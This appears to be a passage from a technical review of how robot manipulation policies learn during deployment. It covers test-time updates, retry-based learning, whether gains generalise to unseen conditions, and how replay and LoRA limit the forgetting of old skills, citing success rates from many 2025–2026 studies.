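4. It switches to the new prompts only if their error is lower on the parts of the image that mattered at the shift, no higher over the whole image, and lower on those important parts in at least three of the four comparisons. Otherwise it discards them.

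About one in five proposed updates passed the check, which seems worth having. In a version with a single prompt, the success rate was 67.5% without updates, 67.3% when every proposed update was accepted and 69.0% with the check. But the check compares only predictions. The old and new prompts both predict scenes that the old prompts' actions produced, so passing can't show that the new prompts would have handled the object better.

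The table gives success rates in simulation for the WidowX arm and a second robot, the Google Robot. Ji and colleagues tested each learning signal with one prompt and with the bank of eight. The last row for each robot shows results for the full VANE design.

| Robot | Signal | Prompts | No updates | From stored data | Updated immediately | Updated after check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WidowX | Own position | 1 | 64.3 | 63.9 | 64.7 | 65.9 |
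| WidowX | Own position | 8 | 67.5 | 68.1 | 67.8 | 68.8 |
| WidowX | Future image | 1 | 67.5 | 68.0 | 67.5 | 69.0 |
| WidowX | Future image | 8 | 70.7 | 69.4 | 70.3 | 71.2 |
| Google Robot | Own position | 1 | 73.6 | 70.7 | 74.0 | 74.0 |
| Google Robot | Own position | 8 | 72.3 | 71.7 | 71.6 | 71.7 |
| Google Robot | Future image | 1 | 64.2 | 64.6 | 64.7 | 65.3 |
| Google Robot | Future image | 8 | 70.1 | 70.2 | 70.5 | 70.4 |

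VANE's main result is a gain of 3.2 points on WidowX, from 68.0% to 71.2%. The 68.0% baseline is a model with one prompt, updated from stored data. The model with eight prompts already scored 70.7% before any update, so most of the gain comes from its design, and learning during the task added only half a point. On the Google Robot, checked updates changed the success rate by between −0.6 and +1.1 points, and full VANE did worse than the simplest model with no updates.

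The table also shows that the results of Zhang and colleagues did not carry over to the base model that Ji and colleagues used. Zhang and colleagues' recipe of one prompt, the robot's own position and stored data gained 3.9 points on their WidowX model, but on Ji and colleagues' model it lost 0.4 points on WidowX and 2.9 on the Google Robot. Immediate updates, which had caused the collapse, did no harm to that model, although the batch size and learning rate were the same.

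### Learning between attempts

A robot that waits until it has failed before updating itself gets a real label, and may still be able to complete the task. In *FAR* (Hao, Syed and colleagues, 2026), the arm returns to its starting position and the robot tries again, with the objects wherever the failure left them. On the physical robot, a person judges whether each attempt succeeded.

After a failure, a value function trained on demonstrations scores the whole attempt. FAR picks out the tenth of the movements after which the expected outcome dropped most. For each of these bad movements, written a⁻, the policy proposes 64 alternatives. FAR discards those too similar to the original or too far from it, and keeps the eight that a critic rates highest as better movements, a⁺. The policy then takes ten training steps to reduce

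−log σ(β[ℓ(a⁻) − ℓ(a⁺)]),

where ℓ is the network's error in reconstructing a movement from noise, β sets the strength of the preference and σ squeezes its input into the range 0 to 1. Reducing this quantity makes a⁺ easier for the policy to produce than a⁻. The update takes between 1.5 and 3 seconds, and FAR also adds small random nudges to the next attempt.

With up to five attempts per episode, FAR succeeded in 63.4% of episodes on one set of simulated tasks and 70.9% on another. The same policy succeeded in 47.0% and 52.2% with a single attempt, and in 59.1% and 64.9% when it retried without learning, so most of the improvement came from retrying.

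Learning accounts for only part of the rest. On a subset of tasks, plain retries reached 68.3%, retries with learning 72.8%, and retries with random nudges and fixed weights 72.0%. Combining learning with random nudges reached 74.9%. The better movements were essential, because a policy that learned only what to avoid reached only 61.3%, below plain retries.

Hao and colleagues also tried to detect failures during an attempt instead of afterwards. That version scored 56.2%, well below plain retries, because the robot kept returning to earlier positions. A necessary step in a task may temporarily lower expected success, which makes it look much like a mistake when it happens.

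FAR also later adds the successful retries to the training data, giving more weight to movements that the critic rates highly. It uses the failures to train only the critic and value function. In simulation, this improved the policy with fewer scene resets than ordinary practice did, because each reset yielded several attempts at a hard situation.

*Verify, Act, Distill*, by Hiratsuka, Yamamori and Morimoto (2026), updates the robot later, after ten attempts at a task. Like Q-Planning, it scores several candidate movements and executes a weighted average of them. It then trains a LoRA adapter to produce those averages directly, using only the successful attempts, and skips the update if there were none. On held-out starting positions in simulation, the success rate rose from 54.1% to 70.6%, a far larger gain than any of the mid-task methods achieved. The starting policy was deliberately undertrained,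 though, and with a better-trained one the success rate rose from 83.2% to 86.2%.

### Size of the gains and evidence from real robots

For robot arms, updating during an attempt has produced average results ranging from a small loss to a gain of about four points, compared with leaving the same policy frozen. TT-VLA has the most consistent record across models, while the gains from T3VF and VANE shrink or disappear when the conditions or the robot change. A gain of a few points could matter to a warehouse that packs thousands of boxes a day, but it wouldn't make an unreliable robot reliable.

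Most of this evidence comes from simulation, including all the results for T3VF, VANE, TTT-VLA and *Verify, Act, Distill*. Liu and colleagues tested TT-VLA on a physical arm with nine tasks, such as putting a lemon on a plate against an unfamiliar background. They report consistent improvements, but with ten trials per task, one extra success raises a task's success rate by ten points. FAR's physical test had three tasks (closing a drawer, putting a lid on a pot and pouring tea) with 20 episodes each. Its success rate was 11.7 points higher than with a single attempt, or seven more successes in 60 episodes, and that gain includes the benefit of up to two retries.

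Walking robots provide some further support. In *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation For Robot Policies*, Alfarra, Mazzaglia and colleagues (2026) used a frozen critic as the substitute signal and updated the policy on board a four-legged robot with a weight attached to its lower leg. The robot performed better with the updates than without them. Walking may suit this kind of learning better than packing, because the robot repeats a similar movement every second or so, which soon tests an update again.

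A heavy load or a slippery floor may last only as long as the task, so the robot may not need to change its weights to adapt. In *Scouting the Dynamics Gap* (Li, Geng and colleagues, 2026), the robot predicts the result of each action and uses the error to revise an internal estimate of the object's physical behaviour. *VLRLA* (2026) gives the policy a memory of recent actions and rewards. In *RoboAda* (2026), the robot weighs several explanations of what has physically changed. All three methods keep the policy's weights fixed during the task, so they can't overwrite an old skill. TT-VLA discards its new weights after every attempt, so replacing it with one of these methods would lose little lasting learning, provided that method can adapt as well.

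## Does deployment learning help in situations the robot was not trained for?

A lasting update could do more than TT-VLA's temporary ones, because what a robot learns in one shop might help it in a shop it has never seen. Papers often call this generalisation, but they also use the word for easier achievements.

Suppose a shoe-packing robot moves to a warehouse that uses glossy black boxes, which its demonstrations never included, and learns there for a month. Engineers could then test it in three ways:

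- *Practised setting*: the robot packs the same shoes into the same black boxes, at the bench where it learned.
- *Fresh arrangements*: the shoes and boxes are the same, but they lie in positions that did not occur during learning.
- *Unseen conditions*: the robot packs boots into a drawstring bag, or works in another building, and neither its demonstrations nor its month of deployment included anything of the kind.

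Tests with fresh arrangements and tests in unseen conditions both measure *held-out success*, the success rate on test episodes not used for learning. But only better results in unseen conditions show that learning from deployment improves out-of-distribution (OOD) behaviour in general. The black boxes were OOD when the robot arrived, but after a month of practice they are part of its training data. If the robot now packs them well, it may have learned only to pack those boxes.

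### Evidence from practised settings

Most results from real robots come from tests in the settings where the robots practised. This is true of RECAP's main results, and Wang and colleagues scored the AgiBot fleet on the same eight tasks it had practised.

In RECAP's one result from unseen conditions, its policy folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours without interruption. But Amin and colleagues started from a model already trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations across many tasks and robots, so it is unclear how much the deployment episodes contributed. Measuring their contribution would require a copy of the model trained only on demonstrations to be tested on the same laundry in the same home. RECAP also trains its specialists separately, so the box-folding robot can't use anything the espresso robot learns.

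### Changed physics

A worn joint or a heavier tool changes a robot's *dynamics*, meaning the same command now has a different effect. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *JEPA-TTT*, tested in simulation whether lasting updates help with such changes. Their agent plans with a *world model*, a network that predicts what will follow from an action. At each decision, the planner proposes 256 sequences of 25 commands. The world model predicts the result of each, and a second network scores the predicted scenes. The planner then searches again near the 32 best sequences, for six rounds in total. The agent carries out the first five commands of the best sequence, then plans again.

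Like T3VF, the agent learns from its prediction errors. It updates only the part of the world model that predicts the effects of actions. The scoring network and the part that interprets images stay fixed, so the agent can't improve its score by changing what counts as a good result. The agent keeps its updated weights from one episode to the next, for 500 episodes.

The experiment covered eight changes in dynamics across four environments. In one, the agent pushes a T-shaped block onto a target while the simulator rotates every movement command by 90 degrees. In another, commands to an arm arrive one step late and on the wrong axes. Every 50 episodes, Zhang and colleagues tested the agent on the same 100 held-out episodes and scored it from 0 to 1.

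The frozen agent averaged 0.267 and the learning agent reached 0.678, with gains under all eight changes. The 0.678 slightly overstates the learning agent's performance because it uses the best of ten test rounds for each change. Over the whole learning period, the agent averaged 0.571, still more than twice the frozen agent's score.

Most of the improvement came from keeping the updated weights between episodes. In a matched comparison with the same number of updates, an agent that kept them reached 0.729, while one that returned to its original weights before every episode reached 0.289. A single episode may contain too little data, which could also partly explain why TT-VLA and similar methods gain so little.

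Zhang and colleagues then ran 500 episodes of learning with the dynamics unchanged and found no consistent benefit. The average best score was 0.691, against 0.679 for the frozen agent, but the average over the learning period was slightly lower than the frozen score, at 0.676. Block-pushing improved from 0.268 to 0.360. A two-jointed arm that had been almost perfect fell from 0.9995 to 0.952, even in its best test round. Scores on the other two tasks hardly changed.

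This control suggests that learning corrected a specific mismatch between the world model and the world, and that extra practice alone did not improve the agent. The held-out episodes had the same altered dynamics as the practice episodes, so the large gains show only that the agent could handle new arrangements under those dynamics. Zhang and colleagues did not test whether an agent that had adapted to one change was better prepared for the next.

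### Transfer to other tasks

Xiao and colleagues tested PLD on unseen tasks by fine-tuning π0, an early model from Physical Intelligence, on between 10% and 80% of a set of 90 simulated tasks and then testing it on all 90. After training on PLD's recordings from nine tasks, the model succeeded in 24.4% of attempts at the other 81. Across the different shares of tasks, the model generalised to new tasks about as well with PLD's recordings as with good human demonstrations. It did not generalise when trained on the same amount of data from the original policy's own successes.

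That contrast is another reason not to simply copy successes. PLD's recordings also contain recoveries, such as backing away from an obstacle, which could plausibly be useful in many tasks.

A success rate of 24.4% still means that about three attempts in four failed. Some of the transfer probably came from the model getting used to the simulated arm and cameras. Models like π0 learn mainly from real robots and, as Xiao and colleagues note, do not work in these simulators without further training. Practice on any nine tasks would therefore raise the model's score on the other 81.

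In *Robot-Powered Data Flywheels*, Grannen, Pan and colleagues (2025) sent a wheeled robot with an arm and a camera along the shelves of Stanford's East Asia Library for two weeks. A vision-language model, which takes in images and text and outputs text, read the titles and call numbers in each photograph. The system compared each reading with the library catalogue, checking both the wording and the order of the books, and kept the 5,019 of 8,232 images that passed. The model then trained on those images.

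After learning from its library scans, the robot correctly read 51 of 71 hand-labelled photographs (71.8%), up from 23 (32.4%). More surprisingly, it also improved on text unrelated to libraries. On the hardest images in two public collections, which include blurred, curved and partly hidden writing, accuracy rose from 24.8% to 46.6% in English and from 30.8% to 38.0% in Chinese. Most of these gains came from the first hour and a half of scanning, and further data added little.

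This is good evidence that deployment data can improve a skill beyond the job that produced the data. However, the skill was reading, and the updates never changed the robot's movements, which engineers had programmed. The catalogue also gave Grannen and colleagues an independent record of the right answer, which few robots have. A robot that packs shoes, for example, has no such record of how its gripper should have moved.

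### Reinforcement learning compared with imitation

Whether learning carries over may depend on the method as well as the data. In *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025, not the TT-VLA team) compared two ways of training OpenVLA, an open-source VLA, to pick up a named object and put it on a plate in simulation.

The imitation policy learned from 16,000 demonstrations generated by a motion-planning program. Liu and colleagues tried up to 64,000, but results levelled off at about 16,000. The reinforcement-learning policy started with 140 demonstrations and then trained by trial and error, with a reward of 0.1 for grasping and holding the right object and 1 for placing it. This training used PPO (proximal policy optimisation), an algorithm that learns from fresh attempts by the current policy and limits how much each update can change that policy.

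Both policies trained with 16 objects, 16 table surfaces and varied positions. The tests then introduced three kinds of change:

- *Vision*: new tables, or shifting textures and noise laid over the image.
- *Semantics*: new objects or containers, reworded instructions, or extra items to choose between.
- *Execution*: new object positions, a new starting pose for the arm, or an object that jumps elsewhere during the attempt.

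The table shows the average published success rate in each group. The last two columns show these averages divided by the same policy's success rate under training conditions.

| Change | Imitation | Reinforcement learning | Share kept, imitation | Share kept, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.78 | 0.94 | | |
| Vision (5 tests) | 0.64 | 0.77 | 82% | 82% |
| Semantics (7 tests) | 0.54 | 0.73 | 69% | 78% |
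| Execution (3 tests) | 0.40 | 0.78 | 51% | 83% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning generalises better than imitation learning in semantics and much better in execution, but no better in vision. In vision, the two policies kept a similar share of their original success, but the reinforcement-learning policy still succeeded more often because it started with a lead. They call the two policies comparable in the training setting, but their detailed results show success rates of 93.8% for reinforcement learning and 78.1% for imitation. That lead explains some of reinforcement learning's advantage in semantics and execution, but far from all of it. When the arm started in an unfamiliar pose, the imitation policy succeeded in 34% of attempts and the reinforcement-learning policy in 80%. With unseen objects, the figures were 45% and 71%.

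The likely reason is that only one policy learned to try again after a mistake. The planner's demonstrations follow similar paths and contain no failed grasps, so the imitation policy carried on even when the object had moved. The other policy practised from a wider range of positions and angles, including those that followed its own errors. For visual changes such as a new tablecloth, Liu and colleagues suspect that neither method builds tolerance beyond the variety of tables used in training.

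It is unclear how much of this applies to a robot at work, because the experiment covered only one task in one simulator. The motion planner provided weak demonstrations, and demonstrations that include human corrections might close some of the gap. PPO also needs a steady supply of new attempts. DPO, which learns from recorded pairs of better and worse attempts, did worse than PPO in the same study. RECAP and similar methods rely heavily on recordings, so they may not get the full benefit seen with PPO.

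### Visual changes

Visual changes can remain a serious weakness after reinforcement learning. Peng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *What to Ignore, What to React*, used PPO to train π0.5, a successor to π0, to put objects on a plate in a cluttered simulated scene. The trained policy's success rate averaged 46.3% with unfamiliar tables, lighting, object poses and clutter, and was 28.5% with new lighting alone.

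The reward tells the policy whether it succeeded, but not which features of the image mattered. Peng and colleagues supply that information by making two altered copies of each camera image o. In o_same, the background is different and the clutter is gone, so the right action is the same. In o_moved, the target object has shifted or turned, so the right action is usually different. Their method, PAIR-VLA, adds two terms to the quantity that training reduces:

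- L_inv = D(π(·|o), π(·|o_same)),
- L_sens = −min(c, D(π(·|o), π(·|o_moved))).

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of action probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. Reducing L_inv makes the policy act alike on o and o_same. Reducing L_sens makes it act differently on o and o_moved, up to the cap c. Without the cap, the policy could keep increasing the difference indefinitely.

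The average success rate rose to 62.9%. Under new lighting it rose to 51.7%, even though none of the altered images changed the lighting. Most of the improvement came from L_inv. The success rate reached 58.9% with L_inv alone and 48.0% with L_sens alone. OpenVLA also improved, from 77.9% to 87.0%.

A simulator can easily produce o_moved by shifting an object and redrawing the scene. A warehouse robot can't photograph a past scene from another angle, so engineers would have to edit the recording convincingly. They may need to do this or something similar, because a month of recordings from one building contains little variety in walls, tables or lamps. If Liu and colleagues are right about visual tolerance, those recordings alone would do little to prepare the robot for another building.

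### More than one way to succeed

*Many Ways to Succeed* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares policies before and after reinforcement learning, averaging results over three groups of simulated tasks. For π0, reinforcement learning raised the success rate from 36.6% to 66.6% in conditions like those used in training, and from 29.2% to 48.1% in held-out conditions. For π0.5, it raised the rate from 66.6% to 85.9% in training-like conditions and from 57.9% to 71.1% in held-out ones. The gain in held-out conditions was therefore roughly two-thirds of the gain in training-like conditions.

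Some of the held-out conditions were similar to those in training. On LIBERO-Plus, the tasks were the same and only the particular disturbances differed. Even so, the evaluation included a comparison with an unchanged policy on held-out conditions, which is rare in this field.

Li and colleagues also noticed that as training went on, the policy's attempts as a whole became more alike, while its successful attempts became more varied. A robot that can reach a stapler from two sides has an alternative when something blocks one of them. Their method, DRIVE, rewards this variety. It collects a group of attempts that share a task and starting conditions, then calculates for each attempt i

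d_i = 1 − (average similarity to the other attempts),

using a measure of similarity that allows for differences in speed. The computer rescales d_i among the successful attempts to lie between 0 and 1 and adds a small bonus in proportion. Failed attempts get no bonus, however original they are.

DRIVE raised average held-out success further, from 48.1% to 53.4% for π0 and from 71.1% to 73.1% for π0.5. On a real two-armed robot, policies trained in simulation with DRIVE succeeded in 88 of 120 attempts (73.3%) across new backgrounds, lighting and distracting objects, compared with 77 of 120 (64.1%) for ordinary reinforcement learning. This difference could be due to chance.

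Li and colleagues also observed that held-out success rose and fell between checkpoints during training and did not track success in the practised conditions. For anyone choosing which version of a policy to release, this may matter more than the previous finding, because the checkpoint that does best on familiar work may not be the best one for unfamiliar work.

### Damage to visual knowledge

Fine-tuning can also remove knowledge that a robot would need in an unfamiliar situation. A VLA is usually built from a vision-language model trained on images and text from the internet. It learns from these about things that robot demonstrations rarely include, such as road signs.

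*Don't Blind Your VLA* (Kachaev, Kolosov and colleagues, 2025) compares OpenVLA with the vision-language model it was built from. The vision-language model had to say where a named symbol was in a picture, and OpenVLA had to put a carrot on the symbol. OpenVLA's success rate was lower for weather icons (32% against 62%), public-information signs (24% against 62%) and arrows (26% against 47%). Both models scored 69% for colours. Only OpenVLA had to move an arm, but the carrot was always easy to grasp, and the equal scores for colours suggest that clumsy movement is not the main explanation for the gap. The instructions in robot training data often mention colours, so models trained on them learn colours, but they seldom mention weather icons.

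OpenVLA had lost this knowledge during its general robot training. Kachaev and colleagues then fine-tuned it on 1,400 simulated demonstrations of one kind of task. To measure what its visual layers still represented, they trained a simple classifier to sort photographs into 100 categories using only the output of those layers. The classifier's accuracy fell from 79.9% before the fine-tuning to 77.5% after it. This small drop followed only a small amount of fine-tuning.

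An extra training term repaired part of the damage by keeping the policy's internal description of each image close to that of a frozen, general-purpose vision model. With this term, the classifier reached 82.1%, and the policy did better in 12 of 13 tests with unfamiliar conditions. For example, success with unseen objects rose from 49% to 61%. Recognition of colours and shapes also improved, but recognition of arrows, traffic signs and weather icons did not recover.

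Freezing the visual part of the network failed in this study, with success rates of 5% or less in every test, apparently because the rest of the network changed and no longer matched the frozen part. During online learning, the AgiBot fleet also froze the part that interprets images, and its scores rose. Freezing may have worked there because the policy had already been fine-tuned on the same tasks.

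Kachaev and colleagues used demonstrations, not deployment episodes, so their result shows a risk of learning on the job but does not measure the harm. The risk seems real because recordings from one workplace are likely to be just as narrow as those demonstrations. A packing robot that trains on thousands of plain boxes could get worse at noticing the arrows on a box that has to stay upright, and tests with only plain boxes would not reveal it.

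### An experiment that would settle the question

None of these studies compares a robot policy that learned from real deployment with a frozen copy in conditions that appeared only after the learning ended. The hardware trials by Pan and colleagues come fairly close, but their robots had usually practised with most of the test objects.

A decisive experiment would start with four copies of one checkpoint. The first stays frozen. The second trains further on the data it already had, to test whether extra computing alone makes a difference. The third trains on new human demonstrations, and the fourth trains on deployment episodes from several workplaces. The demonstrations and deployment episodes should take the same number of robot-hours, and all three training runs should use the same amount of computing. The engineers should choose the final checkpoints before testing them on new objects,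 rooms and instructions, because picking the best of ten by their test results would favour the trained copies.

If the copy that learned from deployment beat the frozen copy but not the one trained on new demonstrations, the benefit would come from having more data, with no added benefit from learning from the robot's own mistakes. If it did better only on the tasks it had practised, it would have specialised in them. It might do worse than the frozen copy in the new conditions, as the damage to OpenVLA's visual knowledge suggests it could.

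The experiment would need more trials than most robot papers report. Each copy needs about 350 attempts to give an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success rate from 60% to 70% at the usual 5% significance level. Those attempts should cover many new objects, because 350 attempts with a single boot would mostly measure how well the policies perform on that boot. Four copies would need about 1,400 attempts, or about 93 robot-hours at four minutes each. A fleet of 16 robots could do that in about six hours, plus the time people need to reset the scenes.

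## Does a robot lose old skills when it learns from new episodes?

A fleet that learns to pack boots may get worse at packing shoes. *Forgetting* is the loss of an old skill caused by training on new data, and it happens because a policy uses the same weights for different jobs. The weights that help close the gripper on a shoe also help close it on a boot, so training on boots also changes how the robot grips shoes.

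In each training step, the computer measures the policy's error on a batch of episodes and moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. If the batch contains only boots, nothing in the calculation refers to shoes. The robot's skill at packing shoes may survive the step, or even improve if the two jobs have enough in common, but the training does nothing to ensure this. *SAMBAR* (2026), which proposes a way to limit the loss of old skills, points out that the loss compounds when training on each new task starts from the weights left by the last one. Every round can move the weights further from the values that the earliest tasks need.

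Researchers usually measure forgetting by training a policy on T tasks in order and testing the old ones again. If S(j, j) is the success rate on task j just after training on it, and S(T, j) is the rate on the same task after all the training, then

forgetting = average of S(j, j) − S(T, j) over tasks 1 to T − 1.

If a robot's success rate at packing shoes falls from 90% to 60% after later training, its forgetting score is 30 percentage points. A negative score means that the training improved the old tasks. The score can make a poor policy look better than it is, because a skill that falls from 40% to zero counts less than half as much as one that falls from 90% to zero.

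### Three studies from 2026

Two papers from March 2026 found little forgetting in large pretrained VLAs, and one from May found a great deal.

Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026), in *Simple Recipe Works*, used reinforcement learning to train a version of OpenVLA with seven billion weights. Their main tests used three sets of five tasks from LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of household jobs for a robot arm. In one set, the robot always puts a black bowl on a plate, but the bowl starts in a different place in each task, such as beside a ramekin or in a drawer. The robot learned the tasks in sequence, with 5,120 or 10,240 attempts at each and no data from earlier tasks. Forgetting was 0.3 points on the bowl tasks, 1.0 on a set with different groceries and −2.4 on a set of longer jobs, where the negative figure means that the robot improved on earlier tasks. Forgetting also stayed low over a sequence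 of 30 tasks.

Liu, Kim and colleagues (2026) used imitation to train π0 and Nvidia's GR00T N1.5, which have about three billion weights each, on four LIBERO sets of ten tasks each (*Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning*). After each task they kept 1,000 recorded moments, roughly a fifth of the task's data, and drew half of later training samples from this store. Forgetting averaged −1.6 points for π0 and 2.7 for GR00T. Small policies trained from scratch forgot between 13 and 25 points with the same amount of stored data.

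In *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?*, Zhu, Hong and colleagues (2026) collected demonstrations on physical robots and trained π0.5 to imitate them. One run covered five one-armed tasks with 500 demonstrations each, in this order: stacking bowls, hanging up a cup, pressing a button, folding a towel and pushing a box. A separate run covered five two-armed tasks with 300 demonstrations each: putting bread in a pot, boxing cola cans, filling a fruit basket, folding a T-shirt and packing a bag. Evaluators scored attempts from 0 to 100, with partial credit for intermediate steps.

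When Zhu and colleagues left old data out of the training, the average score on the first four one-armed tasks fell from 99 just after learning to 18 at the end. The average on the first four two-armed tasks fell from 93 to 25. When they mixed in some old demonstrations, the robot ended up slightly better at the old tasks than when it had first learned them.

The table puts these results side by side, in percentage points or, for Zhu and colleagues, points of score.

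| Study | Setting | Training | Old data in training | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Simulation | Reinforcement learning | None | −2.4 to 1.0 |
| Hu and colleagues, bowl tasks | Simulation | Imitation | None | 78.7 |
| Liu, Kim and colleagues | Simulation | Imitation | About 20% of each task | −6.8 to 5.9 |
| Liu, Kim and colleagues, two sets | Simulation | Imitation | None | 56 to 76 |
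| Zhu and colleagues | Physical robots | Imitation | None | 68.6 and 81.0 |
| Zhu and colleagues | Physical robots | Imitation | 5 to 20% of each task | −1.9 and −1.5 |

### Why the results differ

Zhu and colleagues found severe forgetting when they trained without old data and almost none when they included it, and so did Liu, Kim and colleagues. Zhu and colleagues conclude that real-world data cause more forgetting than simulated benchmarks had suggested, but the contrast between the two papers doesn't demonstrate an effect of hardware. It doesn't rule one out either, because the tasks and scoring differ too much.

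To find out why their method needed no old data, Hu and colleagues changed one part of it at a time on the bowl tasks. Forgetting rose from 0.3 to 78.7 points when they used imitation instead of reinforcement learning, and to 40.9 points when they trained all the weights instead of a LoRA adapter.

With a small network of 12 million weights, measured forgetting rose to only 11.4, although the network's average success rate fell from 66.8% to 13.1%. The network had lost most of its initial ability at each task before training reached that task, so it had little left to forget by the usual measure.

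Size and pretraining therefore seem to help, but they aren't enough to protect a policy from forgetting. All the large models in the table were pretrained, and they still forgot heavily when they learned by imitation without old data. Liu, Kim and colleagues also trained π0's architecture from scratch. With a fifth of the old data in the store, it forgot as little as the pretrained model, but its success rate was 65.5%, compared with 86.3% for the pretrained model.

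Zhu and colleagues suspect *action normalisation* too. A policy outputs numbers on a standard scale, and software converts them into movements using the range of movements in the training data. If engineers recalculate that range for each task, the same output moves the arm differently in each one. Keeping the range from the first task worked best on the physical robots.

According to Zhu and colleagues, the March studies calculated the range from all the tasks in advance, which isn't possible for a robot whose future jobs are unknown. This is a fair objection to the studies' realism, but it can't explain the main disagreement, because the simulated policies had this advantage and still forgot heavily without old data.

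### Learning from the policy's own attempts

The gap between 0.3 and 78.7 points probably arises because imitation and reinforcement learning get their training actions from different sources. Imitation makes the demonstrator's action more likely, even if the policy would almost never have chosen it. The reinforcement learning that Hu and colleagues used, like PPO, learns from the current policy's own attempts, so it can strengthen only actions that the policy already takes at least occasionally. The policy's behaviour therefore tends to change gradually.

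The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence can measure how far a policy has moved. For a given observation o,

KL(π_new ‖ π_old) = average of log[π_new(a | o) / π_old(a | o)] over actions a drawn from π_new.

KL divergence measures how many times likelier the new policy's chosen actions have become, averaged on a logarithmic scale. Suppose a policy picks up a shoe by the toe in 10% of attempts, and practice shows that this works best. Raising the share to 90% gives a KL divergence of about 1.8. If demonstrations instead teach the robot to use the laces, which the old policy did once in a thousand attempts, reaching 90% gives about 5.9. Both changes give the robot a new preferred grip, but the second moves it much further from its old policy.

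Some of the evidence that smaller changes go with less forgetting comes from language models. In January 2026, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues tested a way for a model to learn from demonstrations while training on its own answers, in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*. A copy of the model, the teacher, receives a question and a worked example. The student receives only the question and writes an answer. Training then moves the student's word probabilities towards the teacher's.

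A language model learned to answer science questions, use software tools and reason about medicine, one after another. It kept the earlier skills when trained with self-distillation, but with ordinary imitation each skill declined once training moved on to the next. On the tool task, the self-distillation teacher's KL divergence from the original model was 0.68, compared with 1.26 for a model trained by imitation. The teacher's figure shows that a target close to the original model existed, but it doesn't measure how far the trained student moved. Self-distillation also needs a model that learns well from examples in its input. A model with three billion weights did worse with it than with imitation.

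Reinforcement learning doesn't always prevent forgetting. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, trained vision-language models on five recent sets of problems, including medical questions, navigation and financial charts. With the strongest standard reinforcement-learning method, a model with four billion weights averaged 70.1% just after learning each task and 55.9% at the end of training. With imitation, the average fell from 62.8% to 40.3%. Reinforcement learning lost less than imitation, but its average still fell by 14 points.

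Luo and colleagues argue that the usual KL penalty compares the old and new policies on the wrong data, because it uses data from the new task. When a robot that already handles shoes learns to handle boots, its policy could barely change on boots and still handle shoes quite differently. They prove an upper limit on the loss on an old task, which depends on the KL divergence measured on that task's data. A small divergence there guarantees limited forgetting, but measuring it directly requires keeping some old data.

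Deployed robots often learn from data that are only partly their own. In RECAP, for example, the operators' corrections may show movements that the robot would almost never choose, although restarting each round from the pretrained checkpoint keeps the damage from building up. *ACCRUE* (2026) studies reinforcement learning from stored attempts. Ordinary reuse of old data left a newer GR00T model with 53 points of final forgetting, and the paper's proposed method reduced this to about 4.

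### Replay and low-rank adapters

*Replay* means storing some old data and mixing it into later training. A training step that would make the robot worse at packing shoes then increases the error on part of the training data, so the calculation counteracts that change. The AgiBot fleet uses a similar method, taking about half of each training batch from older recordings.

The replay store can be small. In the one-armed experiment, Zhu and colleagues kept at most 100 demonstrations in total, shared equally among the finished tasks, and used them in a fifth of the training steps. At the smallest setting they tried, which works out at one demonstration per old task under their rule, forgetting was about 9 points, compared with 81 without replay. A small store worked less well on LIBERO. When Liu, Kim and colleagues kept only 0.2% of the old data, forgetting averaged 58 points for π0 and 75 for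 GR00T on three of the four sets.

Forgetting also depends on how often training replays stored data. On the physical robots, forgetting was still 21 points when 5% of training steps used replay. When half the steps used it, performance on old tasks improved, but the robots learned new tasks less well.

Storing a random sample of old data may not be the best choice. *Memory Anchors for Continual Robot Learning* (2026) identifies stored samples that are especially important for retaining old skills. With 1,000 randomly chosen samples in total, π0.5 forgot 12 points, while a smaller policy trained from scratch forgot 5. Forgetting nearly tripled when the stored data included none of the important samples.

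Some skills also need more replay than others. When Zhu and colleagues alternated one-armed and two-armed tasks, performance on the two-armed tasks dropped severely under a replay setting that had worked within each group. They suspect that one-armed training teaches the policy to keep the idle arm still. Replaying more often and counting two-armed episodes double reduced average forgetting over the ten tasks to 2.7 points.

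LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, limits the form of an update. Each layer of a network multiplies its input by a table of weights. To the original table, W₀, LoRA adds the product of two thin trainable tables, B and A:

W = W₀ + BA.

If W₀ has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With a *rank* of 32, B has 32 columns and A has 32 rows, so together they contain about 262,000 trainable numbers, or 1.6% as many as W₀. The product BA can change every entry of the table, but only in a restricted pattern.

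LoRA's limit on rank may not be what protects old skills. Hu and colleagues raised the rank to 512 and still found only 0.6 points of forgetting. Training all the weights produced changes of similar average rank, but they were about ten times larger in total and much less evenly spread across the layers. LoRA also doesn't reliably prevent forgetting in imitation learning. Liu, Kim and colleagues used adapters in most of π0 and still found 70 points of forgetting on one set of tasks without replay.

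Another option is to train a separate adapter for each task and load it when the robot does that task. Later training never changes an earlier adapter, so forgetting is zero. In tests by Hu and colleagues, final success rates were only 1 to 2 points lower than with a single adapter. But training on one task can't improve performance on another, the number of adapters grows with each new task, and the robot has to know which task it is doing.

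### Losses that an average can hide

A robot can forget little on familiar tests but perform much worse on the same tasks when conditions change. In *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough* (2026), Ruiz, Tuytelaars and colleagues repeated the π0 experiment with replay and again found almost no forgetting under the usual conditions. They then tested the old tasks with changes such as a different camera angle, lighting or arrangement of objects. Forgetting then averaged 40, 48, 42 and 16 points on the four sets, and success often fell to nearly zero after one or two more tasks.

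The policy was already weaker under the altered conditions when it first learned each task, but later training removed much of the ability it had. The stored samples showed only the usual conditions, which may be why replay failed to preserve performance under the altered ones. The experiment used one model and one training run per set, all in simulation, so the exact figures could change. Still, a warehouse that tests old jobs only at the original bench could easily miss this kind of loss.

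A robot that has forgotten a task may competently perform a different one instead. In an example from *Beyond Expert Replay* (2026), a policy that has learned to put a bowl on the stove then learns, with little replay, to put it on a cabinet. When told again to put the bowl on the stove, it may move it smoothly to the cabinet, which would give a bystander little warning of the mistake.

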